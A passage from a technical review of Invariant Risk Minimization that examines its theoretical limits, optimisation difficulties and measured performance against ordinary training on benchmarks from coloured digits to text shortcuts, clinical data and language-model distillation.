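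*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. In the two-bit model every environment contains the same four inputs, so the representation cannot switch its behaviour between training and test inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that if the training environments covered the whole space of environments, ERM would do as well. But covering the possible inputs is a weaker condition than covering the possible environments. The original coloured digits have the same shapes and colours in training and at test, and ERM still fails because the frequencies change.

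The theorem also establishes only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find a representation that changes abruptly at the edge of the training data. The safest reading is that a small penalty gives little information about how a predictor behaves in regions without data.

### When the model fits every training example

These results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, measured correlations differ slightly from the true ones, and an exact invariance constraint may exclude every useful rule. For example, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, relaxed IRM finds the correct two-bit predictor. If sampling error changes the flip rates (α, β) to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), only the zero rule satisfies the constraint. A moderate penalty weight λ tolerates such errors, but the right value depends on the sample size.

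A large network can fit the training data so well that it satisfies the IRMv1 constraint whatever features it uses. For squared loss, the gradient in the penalty is the average of 2f(f − Y), where f is the network's output. If f equals Y on every training example, each term is zero. For cross-entropy, let m be the output multiplied by the correct label, ±1. Each example then contributes m/(1 + eᵐ) to the size of the gradient. This contribution is 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.00045 at m = 10. The penalty is the square of the gradient, so if every example has m = 10, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in each environment, and weighting it by λ = 10,000 adds only 0.002 to the loss. A network that classifies most digits by colour and memorises the exceptions can therefore avoid the penalty.

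Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem is not specific to IRMv1. In their model, the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples. Given the label y = ±1, an input is

x = yμ_c + yθμ_s + noise,

where μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular directions and θ differs between environments. The second signal is an intervened child of the label in training and at test. The goal is a low error for every θ between −1 and 1.

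They show that, for suitable signal strengths and dimensions, some linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly with high probability. Also with high probability, a method that is not required to separate the data achieves a low worst-case error, while any method that separates it, even by a small margin, has a worst-case error of at least one half when the directions μ_c and μ_s are random. The ideal classifier, which uses μ_c alone, also separates the data, but no algorithm can distinguish it from the other separating classifiers.

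The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions, any part of the classifier that is not a combination of the training examples is almost perpendicular to both signals, μ_c and μ_s. The classifier's response to the signals therefore depends almost entirely on that combination. To classify every example from the environment with θ = 1 correctly, the classifier must give those examples enough total weight, and they all contain μ_s. Its response to μ_s is then at least as large as its response to μ_c, so some reversal of θ cancels the useful signal.

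Wald and colleagues propose a remedy in two stages:

1. Use half the data from each environment to train a separate classifier for that environment.
2. Use the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, requiring the average output on positive examples to be the same in both environments.

The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the data. Suppose θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Subtracting half of the first from the second removes the unstable signal and leaves 0.5μ_c.

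In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods beat ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM, while the two-stage method remained robust. On Waterbirds, a penalty on differences in the false negative rate stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features. The same penalty in the two-stage version reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

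The theorem covers linear classifiers under particular conditions on the signals, and Wald and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to non-linear ones. The vanishing gradient is more general because it depends only on the outputs. It is a good reason to measure invariance on data the network has not fitted.

### Too strong to optimise and too weak to enforce

Even if the right solution minimises the objective, training may not reach it. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods on the coloured digits, including IRMv1, V-REx, Fish and Fishr. They trained each network with ERM for between 0 and 250 passes through the data before applying the method. Without this pretraining, all nine methods failed at all five penalty strengths. Too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage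 points. Even when test accuracy was used to choose the penalty strength and stopping point, the best results fell short of the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained on shape alone.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a network that already ignored colour and applied the largest penalty in their search range. Test accuracy fell for all six methods shown, as training moved the networks back towards using colour. The researchers suggest that either the constraints have misleading solutions or the penalties are too weak. The second explanation is more likely for IRMv1, because the two-bit model has no misleading solution at these flip rates. The penalty can also be very flat near the right answer, as it is in the running example.

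One remedy is to build a varied set of features before applying any penalty. The Bonsai algorithm first trains a model and separates the examples it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then trains a second model to minimise the higher of the two groups' errors, which discourages that model from relying on the same features as the first. After several rounds, the algorithm trains a single network to reproduce every model's predictions, so the network's representation must contain all the models' features.

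Starting from random weights, IRMv1 scored 54.0% on the coloured digits and V-REx 53.1%. With ERM preparation they scored 68.9% and 69.3%, and with Bonsai 66.5% and 70.3%. Both scored 69.9% with a variant of Bonsai. Bonsai therefore improves little on well-chosen ERM preparation, and its main benefit is that the results depend less on guessing the right amount of preparation. But Bonsai takes a lot of computation. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) tried two ways to build varied features with less computation, which worked better than ERM preparation but not as well as Bonsai.

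Chen and colleagues address the conflict between the loss and the penalties. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. Minimising a weighted sum of the objectives can miss some of these solutions, whatever fixed weights it uses. Their method, PAIR, first trains with ERM and then adjusts the weights at every step to approach a chosen balance between the loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. The table compares test accuracy on the original digits and on a version with the flip rates that make the relaxed test fail.

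| Method | Original digits (%) | Failure case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| ERM without colour information | 72.2 | 86.5 |

Most of the improvement in the failure case comes from V-REx, which on its own scores within a point of PAIR. PAIR's adaptive weights add two to three points over the fixed combination, but the user must still specify how much each objective matters. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues set the relative preferences for the loss, IRMv1 and V-REx to 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹².

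## Measured performance against ordinary training

IRM has beaten ERM by wide margins in experiments that reverse an unstable feature's correlation with the target at test time, but much less reliably on data that wasn't designed to include such a reversal. The controlled experiments are easier to interpret because the experimenter knows which features are effects of the target and which ones change between training environments.

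### Linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) introduced three small problems that a good method ought to solve. Three of the five authors had also proposed IRM. Each problem has five stable inputs, five unstable inputs and, by default, three training environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, the unstable inputs are shuffled between examples, so they carry no information about the target.

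- Problem 1 is a larger version of the running example, with causes and effects of Y as inputs. The noise in the causes and in Y has a standard deviation of 0.1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the environment. (The printed equations give these as variances, but the reported errors fit standard deviations.) The equations for the effects stay the same in training, so the unstable inputs are children of the target that only the test data intervene on.
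- Problem 2 imitates the cows and camels. The animal's features determine the label exactly, but they are 100 times smaller than the background's. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the three environments. It is not a child of the label, and its relation to the label changes in training.
- Problem 3 generates both groups of inputs from the label, so all ten are children. Five have the same weak relation to the label everywhere. The other five have a stronger relation that differs between training environments.

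Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all the inputs. The table gives the average test error over the three environments. AND-mask updates the model only in directions where the gradients of most environments have the same sign. The oracle is ERM trained on data with the unstable inputs shuffled.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
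| 1 (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| 1, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 (error rate) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 2, scrambled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 (error rate) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 3, scrambled | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

In problem 1, IRMv1 removes about three quarters of ERM's excess error, while IGA does worse than ERM. IRMv1's improvement is possible because the noise in the target changes, as in the running example.

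In problem 2, IRMv1 had error rates of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 in the three environments, exactly those of a classifier that used only the background. Aubin and colleagues point out that using the animal's tiny features requires very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. A model that uses the background to avoid all training errors can also satisfy the penalty. Adding environments did not help IRMv1 here, and ERM remained slightly better.

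Problem 3 has five changing features but only three environments, which is too few according to the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. When Aubin and colleagues raised the number of environments to about six, IRMv1 came close to the oracle, with or without scrambling. AND-mask also succeeded on the original inputs but failed on the scrambled ones. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* later reused problems 2 and 3. Problem 3 cannot properly test that paper's covariance method, because the features' covariance within each class never changes.

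### Shortcuts in text

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in training but may fail elsewhere. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on shortcuts with three different origins. They used 100,000 book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles on four subjects, and 87,533 film plots labelled as thrillers or romances. A fixed language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and both IRMv1 and ordinary training trained only a linear classifier on these numbers.

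- For label-generated shortcuts, they inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. This word is a child of the target, and its mechanism changes in training and at test, as the colour's does in Colored MNIST.
- For confounding, a hidden variable altered some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word matched the hidden variable 99% and 90% of the time in training and never at test. It is not a child of the target, but its mechanism changes in training.
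- For selection bias, they chose which texts to include, so that helpful reviews tended to have high ratings, or romances tended to have long descriptions. These patterns held for 70% and 90% of the training examples and for none of the test examples. The rating and the length are not children of the target either.

The table shows test accuracy, with ERM first and IRMv1 second. Random guessing would score 25% on the news articles and 50% on the other two.

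| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews (%) | News articles (%) | Film plots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better than ERM in all nine cases, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate on new data from the training environments.

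In the label-generated tests, the researchers made 20% of the training labels wrong before inserting the words, so the words tracked the noisy labels. In the two tasks with two classes, even a model that read the text perfectly could match only 80% of the training labels, no better than the inserted word did on average. The next table shows test accuracy at different levels of label noise. Its figures come from the search for a good penalty strength and are averaged over several shortcut strengths, so they differ a little from those above.

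| Data and method | No label noise (%) | 10% noise (%) | 20% noise (%) | 25% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, ERM | 41.2 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Book reviews, IRMv1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| News articles, ERM | 80.7 | 64.5 | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| News articles, IRMv1 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Film plots, ERM | 51.6 | 35.0 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Film plots, IRMv1 | 68.5 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

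With clean labels, ERM beat IRMv1 on the news articles by 7 points. The subject of an article is easy to recognise from its content, so the inserted word was of little use to ERM. With a weaker penalty (λ = 75 instead of 100), IRMv1 matched ERM. Zhou and colleagues also found little advantage for IRM on coloured digits when the shape was easy to learn. With 2,000 training images, IRM scored 91% and ERM 90%, while a model without colour information scored 93%.

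The confounding results are less certain than they appear in the main table. In the penalty search, ERM beat IRMv1 at all four penalty strengths, on every data set and at every level of label noise. On the news articles with 20% noise, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRMv1 at most 78.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues still write that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM, and they do not reconcile the two sets of figures.

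Another experiment varied the difference between the two training environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed. When the environments did not differ, IRMv1 behaved like ERM and relied on the shortcut, even when the shortcut was an effect of the target and its relationship to the target reversed at test. A small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more.

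### Shortcuts that carry meaning

Two further tests used more realistic shortcuts. In one, Grunenwald and colleagues predicted people's professions from short biographies. They chose the data so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and never at test. Gender is not an effect of profession, but its association with profession differed between the training environments. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1, which did better on every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

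The other test replaced the names of actors in 5% of film reviews. Positive reviews received the name Morgan Freeman and negative ones Adam Sandler, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The name is therefore an effect of the label, and the strength of the relationship between them differs across the training environments.

| Test reviews | ERM (%) | IRMv1, λ = 100 (%) |
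|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three combined | 73.9 | 70.4 |

With a strong penalty, IRMv1 relied less on the names than ERM did but was less accurate overall. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, gave a combined accuracy of 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but left most of the dependence on names. The strong penalty also overcorrected by reversing the model's response to Sandler's name, so that inserting it into positive reviews raised accuracy by 5 points.

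An earlier experiment with online comments shows that a stable feature need not be a cause. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues predicted whether comments were toxic. They selected the data so that mentions of a demographic group matched toxicity 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments but 10% at test. The relation between mentions and the toxicity label therefore varied in training, although a mention is not an effect of the label. For comments about Black people, test accuracy rose from 48.2% with ERM to 58.1% with IRM. IRM gained 8 and 5 points for two other groups and scored half a point below ERM for a fourth. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a fully invariant model could reach about 80%. They found that IRM was using comment length, which was stable across the environments but is not a plausible cause of toxicity.

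### Natural environments and the choice of settings

All these experiments built their environments around a known shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier work that found less benefit from IRM when the environments were natural divisions of text. In a 2021 study of predicting whether one sentence follows from another, Dranker, He and Belinkov gained little from IRM when they used genres of text as environments, but IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The WILDS benchmark, which covers several kinds of real-world shift, also showed no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training.

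The best-known comparison on multi-source data is DomainBed, a testbed with seven data sets, nine methods and three ways of choosing each method's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on the original IRM paper, introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all the data sets, and concluded that a method for new environments is incomplete without a way to choose its settings.

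Choosing λ is difficult. In the running example, the training risk is lowest at λ = 0, so choosing λ using held-out data from the training environments would give ERM. Using data from the test environment would lead to a larger λ, but users of a real system do not have such data in advance. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 because it worked well on data with a reversed shortcut, so achieving their gains depends on being able to construct or obtain a similar test.

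Results on natural data also vary enough between runs to obscure small differences between methods. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports accuracies for four camera-trap locations. The average is 53.0% for ERM and 50.5% for IRM, but a second run of ERM scored 48.6%. The background in such images is not an effect of the animal, and nobody controlled how the relation between background and species changed between locations.

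Zhou and colleagues suggest that benchmarks like DomainBed are harder for invariance methods because their shifts are subtle and involve many features. In the coloured digits, by contrast, a single feature changes a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that some methods that match the overall distribution of inputs did worse than ERM on three benchmarks with shortcuts, because they tended to align features such as the background instead of the object.

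With large pretrained models, more varied training data can reduce dependence on shortcuts without an invariance penalty. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sets with a growing share of examples in which a spurious feature is misleading. Accuracy on types of spurious feature absent from the training sets rose with the share of such examples, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. The researchers suspect that the models may have needed shortcuts for some of their performance on ordinary images. The experiment did not compare IRM with ERM, so it does not show whether a penalty would have improved the trade-off.

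### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern reveals a problem with the benchmarks rather than showing that shortcuts do little harm in practice. If the shortcut still helps in the test environment, a model that uses it will score well, and a method that removes it will look worse than ERM.

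*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with a small model in which the target label generates two binary features, a stable one and a shortcut. In one example, the stable feature agrees with the label 77.5% of the time in every environment, while the shortcut agrees 90% of the time on average in training. Logistic regression trained by ERM then predicts from the shortcut alone. The table compares this rule with a rule that uses the stable feature in two possible test environments.

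| Prediction rule | Training accuracy (%) | Test, shortcut slightly weaker (%) | Test, shortcut reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Shortcut | 90 | 85 | 35 |

A perfectly invariant method would score 7.5 points below ERM in the first test environment, where the rule with the higher training accuracy also has the higher test accuracy, and 42.5 points above ERM in the second. The trained models are the same in both cases, so which method appears better depends only on the test environment. In Li's model, relying on the shortcut is worse than relying on the stable feature only if the shortcut agrees with the label less often at test than the stable feature does.

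Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's dependence on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, "accuracy on the line" disappears, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. Most of the leading benchmarks they examine still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building better tests from natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many relations at once.

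*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, suggests that average scores can also hide failures within existing benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues searched automatically for groups of test examples on which "accuracy on the line", the pattern of higher training-domain accuracy predicting higher test accuracy, does not hold. On some benchmarks, they found that higher training-domain accuracy predicted lower accuracy on more than half of the test set. Because the method searches for such groups, it can show that they exist but not how often a new environment will resemble them.

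This criticism weakens the case against IRM, but it isn't evidence that IRM would succeed on better benchmarks. In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that training on very large data sets guarantees accurate performance in use, especially when critical decisions depend on it.

### Causal features in tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the older idea that predicting from causes should transfer well. They studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For every task, they selected the features they judged to have a causal influence on the target and compared them with the full set.

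The predictors that used all the features were more accurate than the causal predictors in every task, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners might as well train the best possible model on all available features.

This study tests a choice of features, not the IRM penalty. The full sets could include children of the target, other non-causal features or both, and the researchers did not control which mechanisms changed between domains. Several explanations fit the results:

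- The shifts may have been too mild to make the non-causal features harmful, like small shifts of the child in the running example.
- Some effects of the target may have kept the same mechanism in every domain, in which case the stable blanket would include them.
- The data may lack important causes. Non-causal features can then stand in for the missing ones, while the relation between the target and the measured causes can change from place to place.
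- The selection of causal features relied on judgement, which may sometimes have been wrong.

The first two explanations account for why extra features helped, but not for why the causal predictors lost as much accuracy in new domains. Missing causes could explain both. Accuracy can also fall while the causal relation stays fixed, if the new domain contains more hard cases. For example, if the best causal prediction is right for 90% of one group and 60% of another, overall accuracy is 75% when the groups are equally large, but 66% when four fifths of the people belong to the second group.

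The guarantee for causal predictors applies to the worst case over strong interventions, so results on 16 tasks with naturally occurring shifts do not contradict it. The results do show that the interventions in these tasks were never strong enough to make causal predictors the better choice.

### Patients in other hospitals

Methods that protect against moderate shifts have produced small gains on medical data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies anchor regression and a non-linear version based on boosted decision trees to intensive-care data sets from several hospitals and regions. The anchor was the data set each patient came from. One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead.

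The non-linear version reduced the squared error by around 1% on four unseen data sets and by around 3% on a fifth, from a children's intensive care unit. The linear version reduced it by around 1% to 3% on three data sets, including the one from the children's unit. The researchers consider even these small reductions substantial, though not every data set showed one.

No input in this task is an effect of the target, because every measurement is taken before the creatinine level being predicted. Illness severity and treatment can still affect both the inputs and the target, in ways that differ between hospitals. These results are evidence of protection against such differences, but they provide no direct evidence about cases where an effect of the target is changed.

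### Reasoning problems in different domains

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) also applies ideas from IRM to language models, beyond the reward models discussed earlier. It uses them to train a small model on step-by-step solutions written by a larger one. The larger model, GPT-4.5, rewrote each problem in four domains: mathematics, medicine, law and science. The four versions had the same logical structure, so a small model that had learned the logic should need similar updates for all of them.

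For each direction in the student's parameters, the method measures the variance V of the four gradients and multiplies the average update by exp(−0.5V). The update keeps its full size where the gradients agree and falls to 37% of that size where V = 2. The method differs from the similarly named IGA penalty described earlier. The next table gives accuracy on unfamiliar problems from ARB, a test of advanced reasoning.

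| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 |
| IRM | 69.1 |
| V-REx | 69.8 |
| Four versions of each problem, plain average of the gradients | 75.1 |
| Four versions, with updates reduced where gradients disagree | 79.4 |

IRM and V-REx improved on ERM by 4 to 5 points. But simply training on the rewritten problems gained 10 points, and reducing the conflicting updates added another 4.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data. The rewriting deliberately changes the domain wording between training environments, and that wording is not a child of the answer. Cheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to 89.2% if other versions of the test problems appeared in the training data. When environments are created by rewriting examples, a random split can therefore leak the logic of the test problems.

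### Correcting facts in multimodal models

Model editing changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. A good edit should also apply to rephrased questions and leave unrelated answers unchanged. In *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) added three losses and an IRM-type penalty to existing editing methods for models that process images and text. The penalty follows the adversarial version of IRM by Wang, Lai and Zhong.

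Most of the gains were small. With the editing method UniKE and the model BLIP2, the score for rephrased questions about images rose from 87.2% to 89.3%. With another method, WISE, the score for leaving answers to unrelated image questions unchanged rose from 52.2% to 62.1% on one model but fell from 16.9% to 13.8% on another. After ten successive edits, UniKE scored 81.3% on rephrased questions with the additions and 76.6% without them. The additions increased memory use by about 67% to 150% in the tests that measured it.

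The improvement on rephrased questions seems to depend less on the invariance penalty than on a loss that uses maximum mean discrepancy to match the model's internal features for original and rephrased questions. When Su and colleagues removed this loss but kept the other parts, the score fell to 86.6%, slightly below that of UniKE alone. The environments are different ways of asking about a fact, and the experiment does not isolate a child of the target.

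### Learning from wrong solutions

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use IRM only to explain a result. They collected step-by-step solutions from one language model and trained other models on either those with correct final answers or those with wrong ones. Across five models, training on wrong solutions to mathematical problems led to scores on general reasoning tests that were on average 12 percentage points higher than training on correct ones. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.2% with wrong solutions, 51.4% with correct ones and 65.6% with both. Its mathematics scores were almost identical with correct and wrong solutions.

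The advantage was much smaller for models trained on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. On mathematical tests, these models scored an average of 2 points higher when trained on wrong solutions than on correct ones, but a model with 14 billion parameters scored 1 point higher with correct ones.

Tian and colleagues treat types of error as IRM environments. They suggest that training on many types encourages the model to learn reasoning features that are useful across all of them. But they did not train with an invariance penalty or test whether any feature had a stable relation to the answer. The errors were also less varied than this explanation implies, since 71% of the wrong mathematical solutions fell into a single category out of nine. The researchers also offer an explanation that does not require invariance. The loss falls more slowly on wrong solutions, which may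 reduce overfitting, and many of these solutions contain correct intermediate steps.
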